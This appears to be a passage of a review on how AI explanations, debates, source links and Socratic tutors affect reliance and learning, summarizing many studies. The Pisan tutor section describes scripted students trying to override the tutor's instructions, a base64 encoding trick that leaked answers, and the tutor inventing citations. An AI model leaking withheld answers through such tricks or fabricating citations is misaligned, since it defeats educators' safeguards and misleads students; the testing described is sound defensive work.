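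The gain over ordinary explanations was 0.4 of a question on a test taken immediately afterward, so it shows that people learned something about the task but not whether they would remember it. Predicting the user's mistake may not be essential. Contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise led to a later score of 41%, and the gap between that and the 47% for contrasts with the predicted mistake could be due to chance.

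In another version, people answered first, and the AI then contrasted its choice with theirs. They later scored 43%, which did not differ significantly from the score of people who saw a contrast with a predicted mistake from the start. But they felt less competent and less free to choose than that group, so predicting the mistake may avoid some of the resentment that deciding first can cause.

The contrasts did not reduce overreliance. People accepted 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. This was partly because, when the AI was wrong, it recommended the mistake people were most likely to make and contrasted it with their next most likely mistake, so comparing the two could not reveal the correct answer. People did learn more from the contrastive explanations than from ordinary ones. Miller had objected that contrastive explanations are still attempts to persuade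 users to accept the AI's choice.

### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. AI safety researchers proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could argue over an answer while a person judged between them. They hoped this would let people supervise AI systems with knowledge beyond their own.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on questions that few people could answer from memory. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules and 3D-printed organs, with one true statement in each pair. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable.

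Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three rounds, in no more than 100 words per round. Participants chose a statement, read the debate, and chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. Another group chatted with a single copy of the model, which defended the statement the researchers had assigned it, whether true or false.

The five experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the main result comes from 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The group is small, and its final accuracy is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Its initial accuracy was also about ten points lower than that of the group that chatted with one AI, so it had more room to improve.

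In two of the other experiments, participants also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so their results are a useful check. The last row of the table combines all three groups. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong beliefs corrected | Right beliefs abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, assigned side | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |
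| Debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, all three experiments | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |

The combined gain is about 10 points instead of 16, but it comes from many more people, and their final accuracy is clearly better than guessing. Debates corrected 35% of wrong beliefs and led people to abandon 16% of right ones. The single AI changed people's minds about equally often whether they had started right or wrong. It also raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

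Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which was not significantly better than guessing, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

The largest gain in the paper comes from voting. The researchers sorted 216 debate readers into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% afterward. They existed only in the analysis, since the participants never met to vote. Part of the improvement is simple arithmetic. If three people each have a probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent, an ordinary majority vote is right with probability

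3p² − 2p³

This is 61% when p is 57.6%, but 37% when p is 41.3%. Voting magnifies whatever advantage or disadvantage individuals start with, so it helps only if they are right more than half the time. Here the debates had raised their accuracy above 50%.

Discussing the question in small groups after reading a debate did not have the same benefit. People's accuracy barely changed (63.0% before, 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

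### How far a debate resembles ordinary use

The participants chose between two statements, exactly one of which was true. People who ask a chatbot a question seldom face such a choice. Both sides may be partly right, or the evidence may be so clear that an AI has to invent a case for the other side. In one of the debates, the AI defending the false statement argued that the United States could not have banned supersonic passenger flights because no such aircraft functionally existed, although Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976.

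The single AI also differed from an ordinary chatbot, which normally gives the answer it rates as most likely. On these questions, such answers would have helped people much more than a debate. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges answered about 84% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading anything, while the people who read debates reached 58.6%. The experiment is more relevant to situations where an AI might be trying to mislead its user, or where nobody can tell whether its answer is right, than to ordinary chatbot use.

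Carro and colleagues describe earlier findings on debate as mixed. Short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text they could not fully read. In another experiment, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their own statements were not checked by subject experts.

### Links to sources

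A link lets users check a claim against something the AI did not write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

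The first two columns show what people did. The last two are estimates of how often they would be right with an AI that was right 50% or 90% of the time, if they kept accepting its right answers and its wrong answers each at the same rate as before.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People right (AI 50% right) | People right (AI 90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
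| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

With no explanation or links, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, probably because the wrong answers matched what they already believed. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Links reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6. Links alone worked best when the AI was wrong half the time, but if it were right 90% of the time, people would do better with both links and an explanation.

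When given links, people opened one only 22% to 28% of the time. The linked pages were real and generally accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong, so opening one could reveal the mistake. Links to poor or irrelevant pages would presumably help less. Links also made people more confident in their own answers, including when the AI was wrong.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction. But the contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions.

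In ordinary conversations, chatbots have often mentioned evidence without linking to it. Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed records of real conversations from 2023 to 2025 in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. Among 368,644 exchanges in which the user responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 31.9% of the AI's answers referred to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% included a web address. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The records do not show what users clicked or looked up elsewhere, so they may have checked more answers than this.

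A link to a whole paper still leaves the reader to find the relevant passage. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the source papers. The interface marks unsupported claims and lists the papers' claims that the answer left out. The list addresses omissions, which Park and colleagues found people often miss.

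Twenty-six NASA researchers did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with an interface that had ordinary source citations. In each task, they revised about 300 words of AI-written text about papers on Mars exploration. PaperTrail lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they did not edit the text significantly more. Reliance, measured as the similarity between the original and edited text (1 means no changes), averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations.

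This measure doesn't show whether people corrected the AI's mistakes. Someone who fixed one false claim would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing, while someone who rewrote accurate sentences would appear to rely on the AI less. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning a new interface in limited time left participants with less attention for editing. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable, at 4.48 compared with 5.05. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in editing.

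### Doubt and persuasion

A case against every answer might make people doubt true ones, and the side that argues better might win even if it is wrong.

Two-sided displays can create some unwarranted doubt. In the house-price experiment, showing evidence on all three prices raised underreliance from 18% to 24%. In the debates, about one in six people who started with the right answer abandoned it. Palod and colleagues' small experiment with arguments for and against found no such effect. When this doubt does occur, it matters more if there are fewer mistakes to correct.

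If debates always corrected 35% of wrong beliefs and overturned 16% of right ones, they would improve accuracy only among readers who started out right less than about 69% of the time. The house-price results imply a similar limit. If the AI's predictions had been right more than about 76% of the time, people shown evidence on every price would have rejected more good predictions than bad ones. These thresholds are rough, because people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

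Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model and one of the AI judges, chose the right statement 85.3% of the time before reading debates and 78.9% afterward, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. It corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers but changed 17 of its 162 right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy fell even though it changed a larger share of its wrong answers, because it had started with far more right ones.

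Strong evidence supports the worry about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters chose their topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Its advantage seems to come largely from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

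An opposing AI can remove that advantage because it can supply as much information as quickly. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent makes it harder to persuade people of something false. The single AI talked 44% of people out of a correct belief, compared with 16% for debates. The comparison is imperfect because people could question the single AI but could only read the debates.

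An opponent can offset one side's advantages over the reader only if it has the same advantages. But two copies of the same model may also share a misconception, and then neither will point it out. One side could also invent a convincing claim that the reader cannot check. Links to sources would help, but most people in Kim's experiment did not open them. And a company that wants to promote an answer could pair it with a weak opposing argument, so that a one-sided case looks as though it has survived criticism.

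Readers also have to work harder. Each of Carro's debates could contain 600 words about a choice between two statements, and people who weigh the effort of checking against its benefit will not read that much for a minor decision. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) recommends showing evidence on both sides mainly to experts in fields such as medicine and law, when they are accountable for the decision and have time to explore the options.

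## Withholding the answer: hints, questions and study modes

An interface that sets out the arguments on both sides still does much of the reasoning for the user. In Socratic mode, the AI asks questions and gives hints but withholds the solution, so the user has to work it out. Most of these tools are for students, and OpenAI calls its version study mode. Because the aim is for users to learn, researchers look mainly at unaided performance, meaning what people can do once the AI is gone.

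### One exchange, step by step

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes a mathematics tutor that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and includes the instructions they gave it. One problem asks for the equation of the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. An exchange that follows the instructions might go like this.

A student asks a tutor for the answer, and the tutor instead asks what the student has tried. The student says the given line has a slope of 2 because 2 is the number in front of x.

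The tutor can now diagnose the mistake. The student knows the slope matters but has read it from an equation in the wrong form. The smallest useful hint is that the number in front of x is the slope only when y is alone on the other side. The student rearranges the equation to y = (2/3)x + 5/3 and corrects the slope to 2/3.

To check that the student understands why this helps, the tutor asks what the slope of a parallel line must be. The student says it is also 2/3, but doesn't know how to write the new equation. The tutor first asks what information is needed to write the equation of a line. If the student is still stuck, the tutor reveals that a line with slope m through the point (a, b) has the equation y − b = m(x − a). The student fills in the numbers to get y − 3 = (2/3)(x + 2), which simplifies to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the tutor confirms the answer.

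A tutor has to find out what a student is missing before it can help. The hint about the slope would not have helped a student who didn't know that parallel lines have equal slopes. Bastani and colleagues made this easier by including the correct solution and a list of common mistakes in the tutor's instructions. A tutor with the wrong solution could use its questions to lead a student toward that solution.

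### Three ways to build it

The simplest way to build such a tutor is to give a general model extra instructions that the user doesn't see. ChatGPT's study mode works this way, according to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). OpenAI wrote the instructions with teachers, scientists and education experts, though a competitor could write similar ones for its own chatbot.

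Teachers can do the same in a few minutes. Edutopia's *AI Tutors Can Work* (2025) prints sample instructions for a fifth-grade science class. They limit each reply to 100 words, forbid direct answers, and have the chatbot begin by asking what the student already knows about photosynthesis. The article also quotes instructions that Harvard researchers gave a physics tutor. The tutor could reveal only one step at a time and could confirm a right answer but not supply one.

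Developers can add rules that ordinary software enforces. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a programming tutor that replies only after students have explained what they understand and what they have tried. Students can ask eight questions a day, and each session ends with a prompt to reflect on what they learned. Over three weeks, students' questions became more precise, and about 75% of students consistently wrote useful reflections. But the study had no comparison group, and some students tried to get around the rules.

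A developer can also train the behavior into the model. In fine-tuning, developers train an existing model further, here on teaching, so that it needs less prompting to behave like a tutor. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, notes that Google's LearnLM, one such model, learned to follow whatever teaching instructions it receives, while SocraticLM learned a questioning style directly. A style that is part of the model is harder to inspect, and changing it means training the model again.

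Pisan chose a third method, which is to have separate software supervise the tutor. A single set of instructions has to make a model warm, accurate, Socratic and firm all at once, and Pisan argues that these aims conflict when a frustrated student demands the answer. The tutor, built for two university courses on data structures, ranks help on eight levels:

| Level | What the tutor may do |
|---|---|
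| 0 | Encourage the student |
| 1 | Restate or clarify the problem |
| 2 | Point to a relevant concept, slide or definition |
| 3 | Ask a leading question about the next step |
| 4 | Describe the approach in words, without code |
| 5 | Work through a different problem |
| 6 | Outline the code, leaving the key lines blank |
| 7 | Show the full solution |

Each reply then goes through these steps:

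1. An ordinary program sets the highest level allowed, based on records of what the student has mastered. It never reads the student's message, so the student can't talk it into allowing more.
2. A language model writes a reply within that limit.
3. Another ordinary program removes any solution code it recognizes.
4. If the exchange looks risky, a second language model checks the reply against the limit. It doesn't see the student's message either. If it finds a violation, the tutor gets one chance to revise the reply, and if the new version also fails, the student receives a standard pointer instead.

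Students who have mastered less of the material can get more help, and only the instructor can unlock the full solution.

### How answers leak

Pisan tested the tutor with scripted students. Some honestly needed help, while others demanded code, said a teaching assistant had given permission, or tried to override the tutor's instructions. In the first test, only about 77% of the replies to the manipulative students stayed within the limit.

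The most obvious leaks were pieces of code, such as a template with a few blanks, at levels that allowed no code. After Pisan blocked these, the tutor still sometimes named the exact bug in words, telling the student they had written "less than or equal" where they needed "less than." That sentence leaves the student no bug to find, but a program that scans for code won't catch it. In another case, a user got the model to write the answer in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and numbers.

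The tutor also withheld too much. In the first test, the supervising model sent back to the tutor 43% of its replies to students who honestly wanted help. Some limits were too low to allow useful help with debugging. The tutor also invented citations because its instructions required it to ground every claim about the course in course materials, even when it had found nothing relevant.

After several rounds of changes, the supervisor sent back none of these replies, and every reply to the manipulative students stayed within the limit. But each test had only about two dozen messages, and Pisan used the same scripts to find the faults and check the repairs. Even if 24 messages were a fair sample, finding no leaks would be consistent with a true leak rate of about 12%. Language models did the scoring, and the tests involved no real students, so they didn't measure learning.

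Leaks are harder to define when a task has no single answer. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), a college writing instructor asked study mode for help with an essay on whether social media is good or bad for society. Study mode replied that it would help but not write the paper, then offered a list of social media's harms to choose from and a thesis sentence with three blanks. When the instructor submitted an opening paragraph, study mode rewrote all of it as an "example." Choosing the points and wording them is most of the work of a short essay, so a student could finish one with little thought even if study mode never provided a whole essay.

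Small, permitted hints can add up to the full answer. If a tutor reveals the next step whenever a student says they are stuck, the student can get the solution one step at a time. If it confirms right answers, the student can keep guessing until one is confirmed. Bastani and colleagues' instructions allowed the tutor to do both, and it is hard to see how a tutor could be useful without doing either.

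Students can also paste the problem into another chatbot. Pisan counts refusing too much as a failure because students who find a tutor too strict may switch to one with no safeguards.

### The same model with and without safeguards

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the closest test of whether withholding the answer helps people learn. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the term's mathematics curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and exam scores counted toward students' grades.

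The researchers randomly assigned about fifty classes to one of three practice conditions. One group had only their books and notes. The other two also had a chatbot running on GPT-4, either GPT Base, which was similar to ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the instructions described above. The scores below come from adding the estimated effect of each chatbot to the average for students without AI.

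| During practice | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%, compared with having no AI. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those without AI.

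GPT Tutor therefore removed the harm but did not improve learning. The margin of error on its exam result runs from about 3 points below the group without AI to 2 points above, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Students with GPT Tutor nevertheless thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it, and those with GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse.

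GPT Tutor withheld the answer, but it also had the teachers' solutions. GPT Base had to solve the problems itself, and it got only 51% of them right when the researchers asked it for the answers. Students' higher practice scores with GPT Tutor could therefore come from better information, better teaching, or both.

The paper helps separate these explanations by estimating how students' scores varied with GPT Base's error rate on each problem. By these estimates, if GPT Base always got a problem right, it would raise practice scores on that problem by 36 points and GPT Tutor would raise them by 34. GPT Tutor's advantage in practice scores therefore seems to come almost entirely from having correct solutions. A current model would rarely get the study's problems wrong, so the gap would probably be much smaller today.

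By the same estimates, students who had used an accurate GPT Base scored 3.5 points lower on the exam than the group without AI, and those who had used GPT Tutor scored 2.9 points higher. Neither difference is clearly different from zero. GPT Tutor still looks better, but the evidence that an accurate chatbot harms learning is weaker than the headline result suggests.

Bastani and colleagues think the harm came mainly from students copying answers, not from GPT Base's mistakes. When GPT Base made logical errors on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical ones, although they should have been easier to catch. About a third of students' messages to GPT Base asked for the answer in some form, according to Edutopia's 2025 article. Students with GPT Tutor sent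 more messages and spent 13% more time with the chatbot. Over the four sessions, they increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts.

Students took the exam right after practice, so the experiment can't show what they remembered later or how using either chatbot for a whole term would have affected them.

### Asking for hints or for answers

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested adults with a more accurate chatbot. In three experiments with 1,222 people, some participants could consult GPT-5 while they worked on a series of problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". They then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Sessions lasted around 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and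 the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

In the first experiment, which used fractions, people who had just lost the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI probably kept fewer people who were weak at fractions.

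The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%) but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping (10% against 7%) could have been due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%. The evidence that people do worse after losing AI is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they give up more often.

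At the end of the second experiment, people reported how they had used the AI. The starting scores below are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Use of AI | People | Solved at the start | Solved at the end | Skipped at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
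| Never had AI | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did significantly better at the end than people who asked for answers, and skipped fewer problems. They did about as well as people who never had AI, which is similar to the result for GPT Tutor.

These people chose how to use the AI, so the difference may come from the people themselves rather than from how they used it. The groups' starting scores did not differ significantly, but those scores came from three easy problems, which can't measure how much someone wants to learn. People who had the AI and ignored it practiced in much the same way as people who never had it, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 points higher. The AI can't explain that gap, so they were probably more able or more motivated, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

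Liu and colleagues say it is an open question whether a Socratic AI would avoid the harm. They doubt that such modes would be more than a partial remedy while an AI that gives full answers is always available.

### Tutors compared with other kinds of help

Two more randomized studies tested AI that guides students, but neither compared it with the same AI giving answers.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The students worked through short units of multiple-choice mathematics questions on Eedi's website. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that mistake. The others chatted with a tutor, and each time the website chose at random between a person and LearnLM.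 LearnLM was instructed to use a Socratic approach and was given information about the likely misunderstanding.

| Help received | Right on second try | Right on first question of next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column matters most because it shows whether students could apply what they had learned to a new topic without help. LearnLM outperformed human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The team estimates a 93.6% chance that LearnLM was truly better. That is encouraging, but a trial this small could easily have overstated the difference. LearnLM's advantage over prewritten hints is much more certain.

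Human tutors reviewed all 3,617 of LearnLM's messages before students saw them. They approved 76.4% with at most two characters changed, and a later review of the messages they had edited found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The trial therefore compared human tutors working alone with tutors working with an AI. It suggests that LearnLM can write good tutoring messages, but not that students would learn as much if nobody checked them.

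OpenAI's study involved more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries turned off. Two other groups had different versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students who had study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI. In neuroscience, they scored slightly higher, but the difference could have been due to chance. Technical problems had reduced study time for some of them.

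The company published these early results about its own product. They suggest that study mode can be better than searching the web, at least for some subjects. But no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain in microeconomics might have come from using any chatbot that explains things, rather than from study mode's questions and hints.

### Questions that help people decide

An AI can also ask questions to help people make decisions outside school. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether the reasoning in statements about divisive social issues was logically valid. Some received no help, some saw an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and others saw the same information phrased as a question.

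An example in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, uses the statement that governments can't bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain eventually repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed.

People who saw questions were better at recognizing flawed reasoning than people who saw explanations or had no help. But the AI was always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions reduce overreliance. The question about the Equality Bill also nearly gives the answer. A reader could take any skeptical question as a sign that the statement is flawed and do well as long as the AI never questioned sound reasoning. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a product's real users.

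Later experiments offer some support. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw questions became significantly better at following the AI's right suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones between two phases of the experiment. People who saw written or visual explanations improved slightly, but not significantly. These results don't establish that questions work better than explanations, and the researchers caution that questions could make people overthink or reject good advice. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made people's decisions more accurate.

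Experts may gain less. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) added questions to a tool that predicts how well different treatments will work for chronic back pain. The tool still showed its predictions along with the questions. One question asked when and where on the spine a patient had previously had surgery. Another asked whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50.

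Six spine specialists said the questions would not particularly help them reflect, because they already considered previous surgery routinely and thought the patient's age less important. They saw some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, or for new doctors, who might not realize, for instance, that an operation 20 years ago can matter far less than the tool's prediction implies. The specialists wanted questions that fit the case, came at the right moment, and raised something they would not have thought of anyway.

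Such questions are hard to generate automatically. When Fischer and colleagues had a language model write them, a few referred to information that was not in the patient's record, such as hemoglobin levels. A question can mislead a user just as a statement can, and the error may be harder to notice because a question doesn't openly assert anything.

### When to give the answer

Withholding the answer makes little sense when a user needs a fact. Nobody can work out a medicine's maximum dose or a library's closing time by answering questions about it. Even a tutor has to supply some facts so that the student can get on with the reasoning. Pisan's final version can state general facts about a programming language, such as what a standard function returns, while withholding the solution to the exercise.

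Hints also fail when the user can't supply the missing step. A student who has never heard of slope won't discover it from a question about parallel lines, and needs an explanation or a worked example first.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that an ordinary chatbot can help students learn unfamiliar material. They gave 211 college students up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. In half of the sessions, students could use a ChatGPT account with no special safeguards. On a test without AI immediately afterward, these students scored 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%, and the students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it.

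Bastani and colleagues found the opposite with GPT Base, possibly because their students asked for different things. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. Bastani's students could get credit for a practice problem by copying the answer, and then had to carry out the same procedure alone on the exam. The studies also differed in the students' age, the subject and the accuracy of the model, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered.

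Contractor and Reyes report that the benefits lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. The comparison is weak because only 9% of the students who used AI, probably about seven people, relied on it mainly to write. Students also chose how to use it, as in Liu's experiment.

An AI tutor can also keep asking questions for too long. When human tutors edited LearnLM's messages, 44.3% of the edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because a student was getting frustrated. One tutor described students who had found the right answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. An AI tutor needs a way to stop asking once the student has shown that they understand.

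Many people who use AI at work want a correct result and have no wish to learn the task. Withholding the answer slows them down and leaves them without a full solution to test or compare with another source. If they receive only hints, they can't see where the hints lead, and may not discover that the AI was wrong until they have reached the wrong answer themselves.

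## AI tutors in real courses: trials lasting a term

Most experiments on AI tutors last a few hours at most, and the researchers have students use the tool. In a real course, students can ignore the tutor, open it only the night before an exam, or use it instead of doing the reading and going to office hours. A trial that lasts a whole term includes the effects of these choices. If the course ends with an exam that students take without AI, the trial also measures how well they do unaided on weeks of material, not just on a problem much like one they practiced an hour earlier.

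Such a trial usually measures the effect of offering a tutor, which depends on how many students use it:

average effect = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

Researchers often express these effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.40 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. If a tutor raises its users' scores by that much and has no effect on other students, but only 15% of students use it, the average gain across all students is 0.06 SD, which few trials are large enough to detect. A tutor can also affect students who don't use it, by changing how the instructor teaches or what students think is allowed.

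Two large university trials published in late 2026 reached opposite results.

### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI tutor before giving it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting trial of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in fall 2025. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the tutor to their classes. Fifteen instructors added it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

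The tutor used GPT-4o and drew on course materials that each instructor selected. Instructors could set it to answer directly or to guide students toward the answer (Socratic mode). Direct answers were the default, and only two instructors ended the term with Socratic mode on, so the trial provides very little evidence about it.

Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Homework scores did not improve either. Students with access viewed fewer pages in the online course system, were active on fewer days, and participated 0.90 SD less in its discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students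 whose parents had not been to college.

But Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access to the tutor ever opened it, and about 40% of those had only one session. Bartanen argues that such low use makes the paper's large negative effects hard to believe, and that many of its main claims are unsupported or wrong.

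This objection is serious. By the formula above, if the tutor affected only the people who used it, an average loss of 0.37 SD would require each user to lose about 2.5 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Participation would have to fall by 6 SD per user. Use may have been higher in the sections that produced these two figures than in the trial as a whole, but even at 30% use, participation would have to fall by 3 SD per user.

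If the losses are real, most of them must have come from something other than using the tutor. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post critical of AI in schools, reports that grades also fell among students who never used the tutor. The post suggests that an official AI tool made using AI seem more acceptable. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT for their coursework. That is possible, but nearly all of them already knew about ChatGPT, and the official tool would have had to change their attitudes a great deal to lower participation by 0.90 SD.

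Differences between instructors are another possible cause. The trial had 2,379 students, but it randomized only 30 instructors, who may differ in how strictly they grade. Suppose the average grades of instructors in comparable courses vary with a standard deviation of 0.4. The gap between two random groups of 15 instructors would have a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/15), or about 0.15. Chance alone would produce a gap of 0.29 or more in either direction about one time in 20, however many students each instructor taught. Participation depends even more on the instructor, because students can't take part in online quizzes and discussions that their instructor doesn't set.

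### Higher exam scores at 19 universities

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed their own tools. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three terms, mostly in subjects such as statistics, data analytics and optimization. Each instructor proposed a way to use AI in a course, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to get it immediately or at least one term later. Both groups of instructors received technical help and training, so support alone can't explain a difference between them.

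The researchers compared each class with its own earlier terms. Suppose the average exam score rises from 70 to 76 in a class that gets AI, and from 72 to 74 in a class that has to wait. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes:

(76 − 70) − (74 − 72) = 4 points

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, that is a gain of 0.32 SD. This method controls for lasting differences between instructors, such as how strictly they grade.

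The trial also found a gain of 0.32 SD on proctored exams that students took without AI. The 95% range runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true gain could be barely noticeable or very large, or anywhere in between. A second analysis found a gain of 0.26 SD using class averages, which included students who had not agreed to share their individual scores. The researchers found no significant change in course evaluations or in students' engagement, measured by records such as attendance and homework completion.

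The instructors built many kinds of tools. The researchers classified those in 30 classes:

| What the AI did | Classes |
|---|---|
| Explained course content and answered questions about deadlines and policies | 25 |
| Coached students with questions and hints, without giving away the answer | 19 |
| Provided practice, exam preparation and feedback | 18 |
| Played a client, executive or job interviewer | 8 |
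| Ran simulations, games or demonstrations | 8 |
| Prompted students to reflect or connected the course to their careers | 6 |
| Had students check and improve AI output | 5 |

Classes combined three of these uses on average, so the trial can't show how much Socratic coaching contributed. Comparing the 19 classes that had it with the 11 that didn't wouldn't show this either, because instructors chose their own tools. Li and colleagues also say the trial was too small to compare the tools.

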